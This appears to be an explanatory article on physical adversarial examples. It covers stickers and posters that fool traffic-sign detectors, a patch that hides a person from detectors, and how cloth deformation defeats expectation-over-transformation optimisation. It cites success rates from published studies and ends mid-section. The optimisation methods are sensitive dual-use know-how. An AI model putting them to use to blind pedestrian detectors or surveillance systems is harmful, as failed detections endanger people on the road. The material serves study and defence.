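# Robust adversarial examples for moving, non-rigid targets in video

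## What is a physical adversarial example, and when does a detector count as fooled?

A physical adversarial example is a real object or printed pattern whose design makes a computer vision model produce a wrong output when a camera films it. A few stickers can cause a model to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a printed board can cause another model to fail to detect the person holding it. Researchers have made such objects since 2016. Most of the early ones were flat or stiff, such as sheets of paper, spectacle frames and road signs. Clothing is harder because the wearer walks, turns and bends, and the pattern deforms with the cloth.

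Physical adversarial examples matter in practice mostly for safety and security. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian puts a life at risk. Surveillance systems use the same kind of model to raise alarms, and Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, described a hypothetical intruder who gets past one behind a small cardboard plate. Privacy is another motive. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, count protection from unauthorised facial recognition among the beneficial uses of adversarial techniques, and people with the same worry might also want a garment that hides them from a camera system.

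### Changing a file and changing an object

The idea of adversarial examples began with image files and classifiers, which are models that assign one label to a whole image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) starts with a clean image C that the classifier f labels correctly. An adversarial example A is an image that a person cannot tell apart from C but that f labels differently. Random noise seldom changes the label, even when it is much stronger than the adversarial change. To find a change that works, the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixel values, which shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the error.

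An attacker who edits image or video files can set every pixel. To do this to a working camera system, the attacker would have to break into it and alter the data between the sensor and the model. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker controls only the objects in front of the lens.

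That attacker's pattern has to leave the computer and come back. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the image that finally reaches the model as

x_adv = x + R(M(δ), c)

where x is the ordinary scene, δ is the pattern as the computer produced it, M is the manufacturing step, R is the step in which a camera turns the object back into pixels, and c stands for the conditions at that moment. Both steps lose information. A printer reproduces only some colours, and those inexactly. The distance and angle of the camera vary, the light changes, and the sensor adds noise and may not register a faint pattern at all. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, who describe these obstacles for road signs, add that the attacker can alter the sign but not the background behind it.

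Kurakin and colleagues tested whether altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered images, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped out the pictures and fed them back to the classifier. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, and no pixel changed by more than 16. Their crudest method, which moves every pixel by the full amount in a single step, worked almost as well on photographs as on files. The classifier labelled 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of their photographs correctly. It also mislabelled about a fifth of the clean photographs, so the attack did not cause all of the errors on photographs. A finer method took many small steps towards the label that the classifier rated least likely. It cut accuracy to 1.0% on files, but accuracy on photographs was 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for clean ones.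 Kurakin and colleagues explain that the finer method relies on subtle patterns of pixel values, which printing and photography destroy.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a similar test on six printed images, with a harsher result for perturbations computed only digitally. Printing destroyed them, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack instead computed its loss from the model's predictions on the physical images, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. An attack's strength on a digital file is therefore a poor guide to its strength in front of a camera, and an attacker does much better by including the physical step in the optimisation.

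### From a frame to a detection

Each frame (one still image) of a street camera's video contains many things, and the software has to locate the people among them, which a classifier alone does not do. A person detector draws boxes around the people in an image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO detector, which is old but makes the steps easy to follow.

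The software first resizes the frame to 448 by 448 pixels and passes it once through a neural network. The network divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and proposes two boxes per cell, for a total of 98 candidates. Each candidate has a position, width, height and confidence value. The network is trained to predict a confidence value equal to the probability that the box contains any object, multiplied by how well the box fits the object.

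The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Even a moderate offset lowers IoU substantially. If two boxes of the same size are offset sideways by a third of their width, they share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so their IoU is only 0.5.

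Each cell also outputs class probabilities, which estimate how likely an object is to be a person, a dog or a car if one is present. Multiplying the probability for "person" by the box's confidence value gives the box its score as a person. The software then discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold, which whoever runs the detector can choose. Several boxes around one person may remain, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it heavily.

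Other detectors work differently. YOLOv2 proposes five boxes per cell and gives each one class scores and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of interest, then classifies each one. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are designed to output one box per object without a separate suppression step (*YOLO26*, 2026). All of these detectors output boxes with scores, and someone still has to choose a threshold.

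Whether a detector counts as fooled depends partly on the confidence threshold. If it places a box around a pedestrian with confidence 0.45, the result is a detection at a threshold of 0.3 but a miss at 0.5, even though the network's output is the same. A lower threshold catches more people but also lets through more false alarms, so no setting is right for every use. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.5 as typical, while the default in YOLO software is 0.25 according to *BleedOrigin* (2025), a paper on medical imaging.

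To hide a person, an attack has to push the score of every box around that person below the threshold. If the candidate boxes score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61 when the person wears plain clothes, lowering only the highest score isn't enough, because the detector still reports the box at 0.88. If a pattern lowers the three scores to 0.45, 0.31 and 0.12, the detector misses the person at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, two boxes remain, suppression reduces them to one, and the person is still detected.

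Thys and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem for YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to locate the people, pasted a square pattern onto each one, and ran the detector again. They minimised the highest objectness score in the image, along with two terms that favour printable colours and smooth transitions. To do this, they backpropagated the gradient through the whole network to the pattern and changed the pattern's pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. After many rounds, they tested the pattern on new photographs at a threshold of 0.4. They counted how many of the people the detector had found in the unaltered photographs it still found once the pattern was added.

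| Pattern pasted onto each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower class score × objectness | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% is true by construction, because the detector's own output on the clean images was used as the correct answer. The noise row is a more useful baseline for the optimised pattern, since covering part of a person with a meaningless square already hides about one person in eight. Lowering the class score alone did little better than noise in this test, and it tended to switch the label to another class. One pattern that targeted the product of the two scores came to look like a teddy bear. All these figures come from patterns added to the images digitally. The evidence for the printed version is video footage, in which it is said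 to have worked "quite well" provided that the person held it in the right place. The paper gives no count of frames for that footage.

### When the detector counts as fooled

Later experiments usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test frames in which the detector fails to detect the target correctly. Whether a detection is correct depends on two thresholds, one for the detector's confidence and one for the overlap (IoU) between the predicted box and the target's true position. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, which tests images of people in printed clothes, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep only boxes with a confidence above 0.5 and count the attack as successful if none of the remaining person boxes has an IoU above 0.5 with the person's true position. By this rule, one set of clothes had an ASR of 96.06% against an undefended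 Faster R-CNN, averaged over two wearers who turned in a circle in front of the camera.

Under this rule, a confident box around only a person's legs may have an IoU below 0.5, so the frame counts as a success for the attack even though the detector responded to the person. Guo and colleagues list a narrower measure, the disappearance rate, which counts only the objects that a detector misses completely. The difference between a badly placed box and no box could matter a lot when a car has to brake. Published rates for similar garments differ partly because research teams set these thresholds differently.

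An attack success rate (ASR) also needs a baseline. If a detector misses a man in 10 of 100 frames when he wears a plain shirt and in 40 of 100 when he wears a patterned one, the ASR is 40%, but the pattern accounts for only 30 percentage points.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the detector. The optimisation by Thys and colleagues requires white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the detector's architecture and learned weights. Few attackers would have that for a real security camera, but they could hope for transfer, where a pattern optimised on one detector also affects another. Researchers therefore often optimise a pattern with full access to one detector and test it on others, which they treat as unknown. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) explicitly uses this setup.

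A pattern usually works much less well on other detectors than on the white-box detector it was optimised against. The makers of the 2019 pattern reported that it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) optimised a clothing pattern against Fast R-CNN and tested it on simulated people, with the sampling of different poses switched off. The attack success rate (ASR) was 98.36% on Fast R-CNN and 49.5% on YOLOv8, which was not used in the optimisation. Readers can infer little about the threat to other systems from a success rate unless they know which detector was tested and whether the attacker had access to it.

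### From printed photographs to clothed people

Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial image files in 2014. Physical versions followed in 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images and Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with patterns printed on spectacle frames, both under fairly steady conditions. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier give the wrong label they wanted in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of frames from a moving car. The classifier received the sign already cropped from the scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They suspected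 that a detector's boxes never sit exactly on the object, so a pattern would have to work at many offsets and sizes at once. Other researchers soon fooled stop-sign detectors as well, and Thys and colleagues extended the attack to person detection in 2019.

Two forms of attack on person detectors have since developed. A patch covers one bounded area, such as a board or a square on the chest. A texture covers the whole surface of a garment or object. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. A texture gives the attacker more surface to work with and can stay in view when the wearer turns round, whereas a patch on the chest is useless from behind.

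Moving from signs to people introduced two difficulties. The first is that people vary in size, skin colour and dress, while stop signs are all octagons and usually red. Thys and colleagues dealt with this variety by optimising the patch over photographs of many pedestrians while randomly rotating, rescaling and brightening it, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT). The second is that a clothed person is a non-rigid target, which bends, folds and changes pose, whereas a rigid target such as a sign or a car body keeps its shape as it moves. The 2019 experiment largely avoided this problem because the person in the video carried the pattern on a flat board. On a shirt, the same pattern creases at the waist, stretches across the shoulders and is partly hidden whenever an arm swings in front of it.

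## How does optimising over random rotations, scales and brightness work?

Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises one pattern for its average effect over randomly sampled changes of view, light and noise, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact camera position. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method because adversarial images were known to often stop working after a small rotation or change of distance, and tested it on classifiers.

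### From one view to an average over views

In an ordinary attack on a classifier, the attacker starts with an image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and picks a wrong label as the target. The classifier gives each label a probability. The attacker then looks for an altered image x′ that does the following:

maximise log P(target | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much the image has changed, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. This objective covers only the exact pixels of x′, which show a single view. If the camera tilts by ten degrees, the classifier receives different pixels, which the optimisation did not account for.

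EOT places a transformation t between the pattern and the classifier. One t might rotate the image by 12° and darken it slightly, while another enlarges it and adds noise. The attacker chooses a transformation family T, which sets the kinds of change, their ranges and how often each value occurs, and then solves a new problem:

maximise E[log P(target | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

E is the average over transformations drawn from T, and d measures the visible difference between two images. The constraint compares the images after transformation because the camera never records the original file. This matters most for a solid object, where x is a flat sheet of colours and t(x) is a picture of the object with those colours on its surface.

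In practice Athalye and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty:

maximise E[log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖]

LAB is a way of coding colours so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The number λ controls how heavily the optimisation penalises visible changes. A larger λ makes the pattern less conspicuous but also weaker, so it may fail. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker keeps the same average over random transformations but replaces the target's log-probability with a term that grows as the detector's score for the object falls.

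No computer can average over every possible rotation, size and brightness, so the optimisation estimates the average from a new random sample at each step:

1. Draw a batch of transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current pattern and run the classifier on the results.
3. Compute how the objective changes with every pixel of every transformed image, and trace each effect back through the transformation to the pixel of the pattern that caused it.
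4. Average these gradients, move the pattern a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and cut off any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1.

After many rounds, the pattern contains mostly changes that help in a large share of the views. A change that helps at one angle and hurts equally at another receives gradients of opposite sign, which cancel. For solid objects, rendering each new pose takes a lot of computing, so Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, rendering as few as eight new poses each time.

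### Why the gradient passes through a rotation

Step 3 works only if the attacker can differentiate the transformation. For flat images this is easy, because each of the transformations that Athalye and colleagues used has the form

t(x) = Ax + b

where x is the list of all pixel values, A is a large table of weights and b is a list of constants. Take a rotation. Each pixel of the rotated image gets its colour from a spot in the original, and that spot usually falls between pixels, so the software mixes the neighbours, for example 0.7 of one and 0.3 of the next. The mixing weights depend on the angle but not on the colours, so for a given angle they form a fixed table A. Scaling and sideways shifts give tables of the same kind. Making the image brighter adds a constant to every pixel, which belongs in b, and so does random noise.

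The derivative of Ax + b with respect to x is A, so the software uses the same weights in reverse to pass gradients back to the original image. An original pixel that contributed to a rotated pixel with a weight of 0.7 receives 0.7 times that pixel's gradient.

A solid object needs one more idea. The attacker now controls a texture, and a renderer (a program that draws 3D scenes) produces the image. For every pixel on the screen, the renderer works out which point of the surface is visible there and which part of the texture colours that point. Once the shape, pose, camera and lighting are fixed, every screen pixel is again a weighted mix of texture pixels plus a constant, and the whole rendering has the form

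t(x) = Mx + b

with the background in b. Texture pixels on the far side of the object have zero weight in M, so they receive no gradient from that view. If the object turns, M changes, and the software has to compute it again. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output the texture position behind each screen pixel, built M from those positions, and differentiated Mx + b instead of the renderer itself.

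M also contains the object's shape. This is not a problem for a plastic turtle, because its shape never changes and a random pose needs only a few numbers for the turtle's position and orientation and for the camera.

### A case small enough to work by hand

A four-pixel image shows how averaging affects a pattern. Suppose a classifier scores the target label as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose also that the camera is misaligned half the time, which shifts the image one pixel to the right and moves the last pixel to the front.

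An attacker who ignores the shift copies the weights to get the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which scores 4. After the shift, the classifier receives (−1, 1, 1, −1), which scores −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, the same as a blank image. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) scores only 2 before the shift, but it then becomes (0, 1, 0, −1), which also scores 2.

| Pattern | Score, unshifted | Score, shifted | Average score | Average log-probability |
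|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 0 | 2 | −0.36 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.13 |

The patterns have the same average score but differ in the last column. It converts each score s into a probability with the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 98%, 88% and 50%, and then averages the logarithms. Log-probability is a concave function of the score, which means that each extra point adds less than the one before. Raising a score from 2 to 4 adds 0.11 to the log-probability, while lowering it from 2 to 0 subtracts 0.57. An optimiser that maximises the average log-probability therefore ends up with (1, 0, −1, 0), the pattern that works equally well in both views.

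Shifting the pattern one pixel right has the same effect on the score as shifting the weights one pixel left, from (1, 1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1, 1). The average of the two sets of weights is (1, 0, −1, 0). The contributions of the second and fourth pixels cancel across the two views, so changing those pixels doesn't affect the average score and only makes the pattern more visible. The optimised pattern therefore leaves them unchanged.

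If the classifier's weights are (1, −1, 1, −1) instead, a shift of one pixel reverses the sign of every weight, so the weights average to zero across the two views. A pattern that scores 4 in one view scores −4 in the other. No pattern can score above zero in both, so none can fool the classifier in both, although it is still easy to fool from a known position. Patterns that score zero, such as a blank image, have the highest average log-probability.

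The toy case exaggerates the loss, because detectors are not linear and their networks apply the same small filters all over the image, so they can respond to a detail in many places. But it does explain why robust patterns tend to have broad shapes, since detail as fine as the misalignment cancels out. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) saw something similar with stop signs in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their early patterns were very pixelated and lost strength with distance. Adding a term that favours smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels made the attack work from further away.

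### The published ranges and results

Athalye and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, each with its own family of transformations. They drew every value independently. The noise itself follows a bell curve, and they drew all other values uniformly from their ranges. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a brightness change of 0.05 is a twentieth of the full range.

| Change | Flat images | Simulated solid objects | 3D-printed objects |
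|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Position | anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
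| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

Athalye and colleagues used wide colour ranges for printed objects because colours varied from one 3D print to the next. They optimised for a texture that would tolerate this variation instead of measuring it.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested the method on flat images using 1,000 photographs, each with a random target label, and ran each altered image through 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the tests and the correct label in 0.9%. It gave the target label to the unaltered photographs in 0.01% of tests, so chance explains almost none of the result.

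The simulated solid objects were ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, each with 20 random target labels. Over 100 random poses per texture, the average success rate was 83.4%. The standard deviation across the 200 textures was 21.7 percentage points, with a long tail of textures that had low success rates. The solid objects also needed an average change per pixel about a hundred times that of the flat images.

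Both figures come from transformations drawn from the same family that the optimisation used, so they measure how well it solved its own problem. Photographs are a harder test because real light, cameras and printing can vary beyond the ranges used in the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle with "rifle" as the target and a baseball with "espresso", walked around each one and took 100 pictures.

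| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled ordinary prints of the same objects correctly every time. When it did not give an adversarial object the target label, it often chose something related, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. Counting any wrong label as a success raises the rates to 98% and 90%. Two objects are a small sample, and their results differ enough that 82% may not be typical. Still, the experiment showed that a real object can fool a classifier from nearly all sides.

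Athalye and colleagues say the method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen family, and they describe their own model of rendering and photography as crude. The method fails if the attacker allows too small a change to the object or chooses too broad a family. Their extreme example is a transformation that sets every pixel to a random value, which erases any pattern. When the method works, a broader family requires a more visible pattern. An image needs a smaller change to withstand rotations of up to 30° than to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

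An attacker therefore has to choose ranges of rotation, scale and brightness that cover how the target will really vary and not much more. This is fairly easy for a sign on a pole.

### The stop-sign dispute

Traffic signs were the first serious test, and for about a year researchers disagreed over whether the threat existed. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat such attacks. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard single-view attacks, printed them on office paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the ordinary signs but only 29% of those altered with the most effective attack. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the effect had almost disappeared. The figures at 1.5 metres are weak evidence, though, because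 YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the ordinary signs at that distance. In the same study, an attack on a classifier grew stronger with distance, and Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at one distance. They asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

For the stickers described above, Eykholt and colleagues also optimised an average, but over a mixture of real and artificial views. They photographed real signs at various distances, angles and light levels, and added random crops and brightness changes by computer. They argued that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects. Either approach can work for a flat sign, but Athalye and colleagues objected that the mixed approach requires many photographs of each object and has no obvious extension to solid shapes, which have no simple mapping from texture to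 image.

Lu and colleagues, whose detectors still found the stickered signs, attributed the difference mainly to the crop. The classifier in the sticker experiment received a 32 by 32 pixel image, cropped tightly around the sign and resized. This brings near and distant signs to the same size and removes much of the slant, so the stickers might never have been tested against the changes they supposedly withstood. It is also unclear why the network's errors would be arranged to match changes of viewpoint, as they must be if one pattern works across two angles and a range of distances. One possible explanation, which Lu and colleagues considered unproven, is that training on many views of each object arranges the errors in the same way as the correct answers.

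In the final version of their paper, Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had cropped every image by hand, and added a test with random crops. In that test, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on another, compared with 100% and 80% in the laboratory tests with hand-made crops. The classifiers gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases. Hand-cropping had inflated the results, but the stickers usually worked without it. These results were for classifiers and did not settle the question about detectors.

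In December 2017 the sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, used the same principle as EOT, but with recorded views in place of random ones. They filmed real stop signs as the camera approached, then minimised Faster R-CNN's average score over frames from 12 of the videos. All three of their patterns fooled the detector when pasted digitally into other videos. When printed and fixed to a real sign, two of them fooled it only occasionally. The third had by far the most extreme changes, and the detector missed the sign in a drive-by video, though the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind it had helped.

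*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) then applied EOT directly to Faster R-CNN. The attack has to cause a misclassification in every proposed region that covers the sign, and Faster R-CNN also discards surplus regions in a step that has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues ran the proposal stage, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and averaged the attack's loss over those regions and the random transformations. They mounted the printed sign next to an ordinary one in a car park and drove towards both. The detector found the ordinary sign in all 405 frames and the altered sign in one. It labelled the altered sign a person in 190 frames and found nothing there in the other 214.

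In Chen and colleagues' experiments, success also depended closely on the choices made in the optimisation. Faster R-CNN recognised all three of their strongest designs as stop signs in indoor photographs taken from 60° to the side, which they attribute to not having simulated that kind of slant. A less conspicuous version of the "person" sign produced the intended label in 13% of the indoor photographs, compared with 87% for the stronger version. The designs mostly failed against other detectors, six of which detected the sign optimised without a target label in all 15 indoor photographs.

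Eykholt and colleagues published their own attack on detectors in July 2018. Their earlier method had failed as soon as the sign moved to a different part of the image, as Lu and colleagues would have predicted. They added random position and rotation to the transformations and minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They then filmed the signs, starting about nine metres away and stopping when the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. They optimised the attack using only YOLOv2.

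| Altered sign | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The confidence threshold was 0.1 for YOLOv2 and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN, so the Faster R-CNN figures probably overstate the attack's success. The results also don't include a miss rate for an ordinary sign on the same route, which Chen and colleagues did provide.

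By the middle of 2018 the dispute was largely settled. Lu and his co-authors had been right that single-view patterns fade with distance and that fooling a classifier on neat crops proves little about a detector. They had also asked whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions, and one could on flat signs at moderate range, provided the attacker had full access to the detector and the pattern could be plainly visible. A different objection remained. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 critique of the field's threat models, points out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and that self-driving cars must be able to cope with missing signs anyway.

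### Signs in front of production cars

The experiments so far used detectors that anyone can download. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system in a car. The attack also relied on random changes to the image during optimisation, and the attackers had no access to the system's network.

The attacks worked much less often in later tests on more cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They optimised each attack against two public detectors, then tested it on four recent car models from top-selling brands in the United States. They tested 30 combinations in total, using stop signs and speed limit signs, and drove past each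 one three times. The car displayed the sign correctly on every run in 28 combinations and failed on every run in the other two, which both involved a stop sign and the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to unfamiliar detectors.

Part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a system, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose the approach lasts five seconds, the car needs one second to store a sign, and the pattern has an independent 50% chance of working in each second. The pattern then hides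 the sign for the whole approach with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With the same chance per second, a fake sign, which has to work only once, succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

This makes average success over frames a poor summary, and EOT maximises an average. When Wang and colleagues tested their copy of the sticker attack on the detector it was built for, it succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% at distances between five and ten metres. They estimate that it would hide the sign from a system with memory 6.6% of the time. Memory can't be the only reason that cars resist these attacks, because the one car without it also resisted all six versions they tried. For that car, the more likely reason is that the patterns did not transfer to its detector.

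*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer result that is consistent with the calculation for fake signs. The team printed posters that look like logos or graffiti to a person but that a detector labels as a stop sign or a speed limit sign. They designed the posters by steering a text-to-image generator instead of adjusting individual pixels, and again applied random transformations during the optimisation. The posters worked in 83.3% of frames across various angles, light levels and distances of up to 30 metres. At night, the success rate fell to 47.8% for the fake stop sign but stayed at 96.6% for the fake speed limit sign. On the commercial systems of two leading car brands, the success rate was 97%.

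Ma and colleagues also compared their method with an older one that, unlike theirs, adjusts individual pixels, using random sizes and rotations of up to 15°. The older method's fake sign succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was optimised against, but averaged only 17.0% across eight detectors, compared with 82.7% for the new method. EOT averages over views but keeps the detector fixed, so a pattern can work from many views and still depend on the peculiarities of one network.

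### A cardboard patch for people

Thys and colleagues applied EOT to people, using a cardboard square about 40 cm wide. Besides averaging over many pedestrians, they rotated the patch by up to 20° either way, varied its size, brightness and contrast at random, and added noise. They always placed it at the same spot relative to the box drawn by the detector. They used a collection of full-length pedestrian photographs rather than more varied collections, in which a lone hand can count as a person and there is no consistent place for a patch.

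The figure above of 26.46% of people still detected comes from tests on new photographs, but with the same random transformations that the optimisation used. Like the 96.4% for flat images, it measures success within the chosen range of transformations. Most of the failures occurred where the patch was off-centre, which the optimisation did not allow for.

The transformations also leave out tilt away from the camera, which defeated Chen and colleagues' stop signs at 60°. Someone holding a board can make up for much of this by keeping it upright, centred and facing the camera. Someone wearing a printed shirt has less control, and Thys and colleagues expected that designing one would take "a sophisticated clothing simulation".

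## Why do these transformations fail to describe a walking person?

Random rotations, scalings and brightness changes treat a pattern as a flat picture that moves as a whole. This is accurate for the cardboard square that Thys and colleagues used. A printed shirt curves around the body and folds, so different parts of the print move differently at the same time.

### One map for the whole pattern

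Give every point of a printed pattern the coordinates x and y, and let u and v be the place where that point lands in the camera image. Any mixture of rotating, scaling, shearing and shifting gives an affine map:

u = ax + by + c
v = dx + ey + f

Six numbers fix the position of every point. When a board tilts away from a nearby camera, its far edge also looks smaller than its near edge, which takes two more numbers:

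u = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)
v = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

This is a perspective map, or homography. *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) explains why it is the right map for flat patches. A rigid movement applies the same rotation and shift to every point of the board, and the camera then divides each point's sideways position by its distance. For points in one plane, the result always has the form above, so eight numbers describe any view of a flat board, apart from flaws in the lens.

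Both kinds of map keep straight lines straight, and neither can make one part of the pattern cover another. On clothing, however, a horizontal stripe around the chest looks curved to a camera mounted above head height, and a fold can hide a strip in the middle of a print.

Garment simulations use many more numbers. They usually represent a garment as a mesh with separate unknowns for each point, so a finer mesh needs more numbers, as Chen, Tran and Parashar (2026) note in *Patch-based Representation and Learning for Efficient Deformation Modeling*. Their method, designed to be compact, divides the garment into small pieces and gives each piece a size, a position, an orientation and a polynomial for its shape. With second-order polynomials, each piece needs 13 numbers, so a garment of 20 pieces needs 260.

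Most fabric bends easily but stretches little, though, which limits the shapes cloth can take. Chen, Tran and Parashar therefore penalise changes in distance along the surface, as if the garment were a bent sheet of paper, but allow some local stretching so that the cloth does not pass through the body. The two calculations below assume no stretching, so all the distortion in them comes from how a bent surface appears in a flat picture.

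### A print around a torso

Suppose that a print 30 cm wide wraps around a torso, which for simplicity is an upright cylinder with a radius of 15 cm, and that the camera is far enough away for perspective not to matter. A point s centimetres from the middle of the print, measured along the cloth, lies s/15 radians around the cylinder. If the wearer turns by an angle φ, the point appears at

u = 15 sin(s/15 + φ)

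centimetres from the centre line of the body.

| Part of the print | Cloth | Apparent width, facing the camera | Apparent width, turned by 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 15 cm | 12.6 cm | 14.4 cm |
| Right half | 15 cm | 12.6 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Whole print | 30 cm | 25.2 cm | 21.9 cm |

In the front view, shrinking the flat pattern to about 0.90 of its width puts every point within 0.9 cm of its true position. Random scaling and shifting during the optimisation could plausibly cover an error of that size. After the turn, the left half needs a scale of 0.96 and the right half a scale of 0.50, so even the best combination of one scale and one shift leaves some points about 1.8 cm out of place.

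A perspective map can shrink one side more than the other, so it can be made to match both edges and the middle. But it then makes the left edge 1.9 times as tall as the right edge, whereas on the torso both edges keep the same height. A real board also never looks this distorted at ordinary distances. When a flat board 30 cm wide is turned by 30° at a distance of three metres, its two halves differ in apparent width by only about 5%.

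At a turn of about 33°, the right edge of the print reaches the side of the body, and turning further hides that edge. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) reports a similar effect with a real shirt. The shirt worked well up to about 20°, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30°. The paper attributes this drop to part of the pattern being out of sight.

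EOT can handle a curved surface with a fixed shape, as the printed turtle of Athalye and colleagues showed. An attacker could treat a shirt on a shop dummy the same way, but a shirt on a walking person changes shape from one frame to the next.

### Folds

Now suppose that the cloth lies in regular waves, 5 cm from one crest to the next, which rise and fall by 1 cm either side of the middle. At the steepest points the surface slopes at 2π/5, or about 1.26, which is an angle of roughly 51.5°. Seen face on, a centimetre of cloth there covers only

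1 / √(1 + 1.26²) ≈ 0.62

centimetres of the picture. On the crests and in the troughs it covers a full centimetre. The pattern therefore switches between full width and 0.62 of its width every 1.25 cm.

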